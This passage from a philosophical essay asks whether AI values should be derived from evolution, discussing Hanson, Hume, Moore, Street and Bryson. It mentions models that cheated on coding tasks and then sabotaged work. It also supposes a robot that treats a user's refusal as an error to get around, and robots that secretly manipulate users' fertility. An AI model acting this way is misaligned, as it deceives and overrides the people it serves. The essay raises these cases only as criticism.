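A machine could also learn values from people without any theory of where those values came from. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that people can't adequately describe their values in rules, so machines should learn them statistically. To stop a machine from changing people until they are easy to please, he proposes that it judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. Language models already learn much about human wants from text, which is part of Heylighen's argument that they are unlikely to plan atrocities. Evolutionary theory is most useful to such systems where data about people are scarce or ambiguous.

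### Whether values that ignore descendants will disappear

Hanson, the economist, gives a different reason for taking fitness seriously. He predicts in *On Evolved Values* that with enough further evolution, our descendants will consciously value having more descendants. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Selection favours creatures that act as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants compared with their rivals.
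2. Humans achieve this through a jumble of habits and desires, which fit the conditions in which they evolved.
3. When conditions keep changing, a mind that directly values descendants can work out what to do more effectively than a mind with fixed desires.
4. So, if selection continues, minds that directly value descendants will become more common.

This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's result that a desire for descendants alone would suit an animal that fully understood the world. Hanson thinks it applies to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under any form of government. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those good at influencing it.

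He accepts that people may prefer other goals but warns that their tendencies will then become rarer. His example is someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of their own long-term reproduction. If each member of one family line builds one bridge but the line shrinks by a tenth each generation, it will never build more than 10 bridges for each founder. A second line whose members build half as many bridges each but keep up their numbers will have built more in total by the seventeenth generation.

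The example gives someone who loves bridges a reason to raise children who will also build them, but not a reason to care only about children. A patient agent that values something other than reproduction might therefore reproduce to preserve its values. It would still be at a disadvantage if it eventually built bridges with resources that its rivals spent on offspring.

Hanson thinks the only way to prevent the outcome he predicts is to stop or greatly slow evolution. This would require a strong government over all of civilisation, and he thinks it would not be worth the resulting stagnation. He later added that there may be many stable outcomes, including some in which maximising reproduction also serves other values, though these might be hard to maintain.

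Hanson's argument is a conditional prediction, which he calls disturbing. It is weakest where people control which machines get copied. Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't follow that anyone should help bring the outcome about, just as a doctor who predicts that an infection will spread has no duty to spread it.

### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. An argument for basing machine values on evolution can make the same move:

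1. Natural selection gave people a tendency to favour their own relatives.
2. Therefore, a machine ought to favour its user's relatives.

The conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, such as "Machines ought to promote whatever tendencies selection gave to people." Biology can't supply this premise, because it is a claim about what ought to happen. The premise is also hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if men had an evolved tendency to kill their stepchildren, as lions kill unrelated cubs, this wouldn't show that they ought to. Darwin imagined that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and a robot that took its values from the evolution of such people would help them do it.

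Dearnaley replies that goals must have entered the world somewhere between chemistry and psychology, and that evolution explains how. He uses "ought" as an engineer does when saying that a bridge ought to have stronger beams. He leaves aside the question of what has moral authority, which he considers irrelevant to AI alignment.

This position is consistent, but it doesn't settle what a machine should value. The bridge ought to have stronger beams because its users want it to stay up. Similarly, someone has to choose a household robot's aim before an engineer can say what it ought to do, and the woman who doesn't want children would not choose maximising her fitness as that aim.

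Evolution has a more modest use if the extra premise is "A robot ought to help its user get what she wants on reflection." That premise comes from ethics, and facts about evolution can help the robot predict what she wants. *On the Naturalistic Fallacy* makes a related argument for evolutionary ethics, that any discipline that explains how values originate may help answer moral questions.

If the robot treats evolution as evidence, it may start by guessing that the childless woman wants children, but it will drop the guess when she says she doesn't. If it instead treats evolution as a justification, it will regard her decision as an error and look for a way around it.

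### Moore's open question

One could try to close Hume's gap by definition. If "good" simply meant "raises fitness", any fact about fitness would also be a fact about goodness. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave an argument against all definitions of this kind in 1903. Applied to fitness, it runs:

1. If "good" meant "raises fitness", nobody who understood the words could seriously ask whether something that raises fitness is good. It would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.
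2. People can seriously ask this. They can ask, for example, whether it would be good for the sick man to refuse treatment.
3. So "good" does not mean "raises fitness".

Moore went further and concluded that goodness is not a natural property. Naturalists, who think that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, reject this step. "Water" and "H₂O" have different meanings, so people could once seriously wonder whether water was H₂O, yet it is. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even though the word "good" doesn't mean that property.

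The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that goodness is fitness. Chemists had strong evidence that water is H2O, and a defender of fitness would need a comparable reason to identify goodness with fitness. The three household cases count against that identification.

Moore called the mistake he was attacking the "naturalistic fallacy", and people now use the phrase for several different errors. *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* (2006) complains that many people treat the fallacy as proof that facts about nature can never bear on values, which Moore's argument doesn't prove. *Why evolution doesn't explain value* (2011), a blog post, says that people can sometimes legitimately infer an "ought" from an "is", but criticises the novelist Ayn Rand for deriving an ultimate value from the mere fact that living things exist.

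### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Hume and Moore left open the possibility that people's moral beliefs are broadly true and that a machine could learn the truth from them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, challenges this. Her target is realism, the view that some truths about value hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. Her argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on people's judgements about value. People everywhere tend to think that they have a reason to stay alive and owe more to their own children than to strangers.
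2. The realist must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value or that it has some relation.
3. If it has none, most of our judgements are probably wrong. Street compares this to sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course.
4. If the realist says that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truths, this is a scientific hypothesis with a better rival. Judging that you should help those who help you may have spread because it led to useful behaviour, as pulling your hand away from a hot surface does. This explanation is simpler because it works whether or not the judgement is true.
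5. So realism can't explain why our judgements would be reliable, and we should reject it.

Street thinks truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things, including the attitudes they would hold after reflection, so she doesn't conclude that nothing matters. She also stresses that her evolutionary premise is partly speculative. She thinks selection acted directly on simple tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its young, and only indirectly on the judgements people put into words.

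A realist can reply that evolution alone has not determined people's values, because people have reflected on their instincts and rejected some of them, such as hostility to strangers. Street answers that people can test a value judgement only against other value judgements. If evolution has distorted them all, people who reflect on their values are using distorted judgements to correct distorted judgements.

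According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher William FitzPatrick objects that Street's argument assumes too much. People can understand quantum physics, though no ancestor had more children because of it. They may likewise have recognised that human trafficking is wrong because it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims' rights. In that case, evolution hasn't shaped all moral beliefs, and people can use the ones it hasn't shaped to correct the rest. FitzPatrick's reply shows that Street's first step needs more support than she gives it. It doesn't prove that moral reflection discovers independent truths, and there is no agreed moral equivalent of the experiments physicists use to check their theories.

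David Copp, a naturalist, accepts that evolution greatly influenced our moral beliefs but denies that this is a problem. He holds that moral truths concern the rules that allow a society to survive, cooperate and live in peace. If he is right, selection in social groups would have pushed those beliefs roughly towards the truth. Street later replied that Copp finds this theory plausible because evolution shaped his intuitions too.

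David Enoch, a realist, suggests that survival and reproduction may happen to be good. If so, selection gave people many true beliefs by favouring beliefs that promoted survival and reproduction. But the belief that survival is good may itself be a product of selection. Even if Enoch is right, fitness need not be the only good. If survival is good, the sick man's 40 extra years count in favour of treatment even though he will have no children.

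Other philosophers use similar arguments to discredit particular beliefs. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that people's partiality to their families is no guide to what is right, because selection produced it. They want everyone's welfare to count equally. Dearnaley, by contrast, takes the evolutionary origin of a shared preference as a reason to include it among the values a machine should learn. The biological facts are the same in both cases, so choosing between these positions requires a moral argument.

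None of these theories supports the household robot's rule. If Street is right, the robot should look to what people value on reflection. If FitzPatrick is right, it should respond to moral reasons such as suffering and consent. On Copp's view, it should follow rules that help society work. A society that needed more children might have a rule encouraging parenthood, but it would struggle to keep people cooperating if their own robots tricked them.

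### Ethics and machines as things people design

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016) questions whether anyone can discover the right place for machines by looking at nature. She argues that ethical systems evolved together with human societies and help them function. When people valued human life less relative to other resources, murder was more common and societies punished it less. Because people make both their ethical rules and their machines, they have to decide what each should be like.

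Bryson illustrates the social role of good behaviour with yeast. Some strains use their own resources to release large amounts of enzymes that digest food outside the cell, and other strains eat the digested food without contributing. A mixture of the two uses food most efficiently, and the best proportion changes with the food supply. She suggests that the right amount of self-sacrifice in human societies may vary too. She adds that the evolutionary roots of ethics shape people's intuitions but don't entirely determine how ethics should develop.

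Bryson traces every human value, "from æsthetics to peace to winning", to our origins as apes. Dearnaley thinks this kind of origin helps define what a machine should aim at, but Bryson sees no coherent reason to build machines that share human preferences and compete with people to satisfy them. She would make AI an extension of people's motives, without a desire for status or a fear of death.

A machine can help people get what they want without wanting it for itself. An AI town planner, for example, only needs to know that people like parks. One of Dearnaley's readers joked that an AI system that shared the human love of greenery might start demanding pot plants in its data centre. Evolutionary science can contribute to a machine's knowledge of human values, but proposal 4, read literally, seems to require the machine to have those values itself.

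Bryson's view has two weaknesses. She ties moral action to what a society considers beneficial, which makes it hard to criticise a society that benefits from an injustice such as slavery. She also writes that people have "perfect control over when and how a robot is created", but the models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage work, though nobody had trained them to do so. Designers can choose what they try to build, but they don't always succeed in building it. Bryson anticipates part of this objection and holds that unexpected behaviour in a complex system doesn't reduce its designers' responsibility.

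That responsibility extends to the choice of a machine's goal. A country worried about its falling birth rate could debate it openly and pay for nurseries or parental leave. If a company instead built household robots that secretly worked to increase their users' fertility, Bryson would hold the company responsible for what the robots did, and it couldn't excuse itself by saying that the goal came from evolution.
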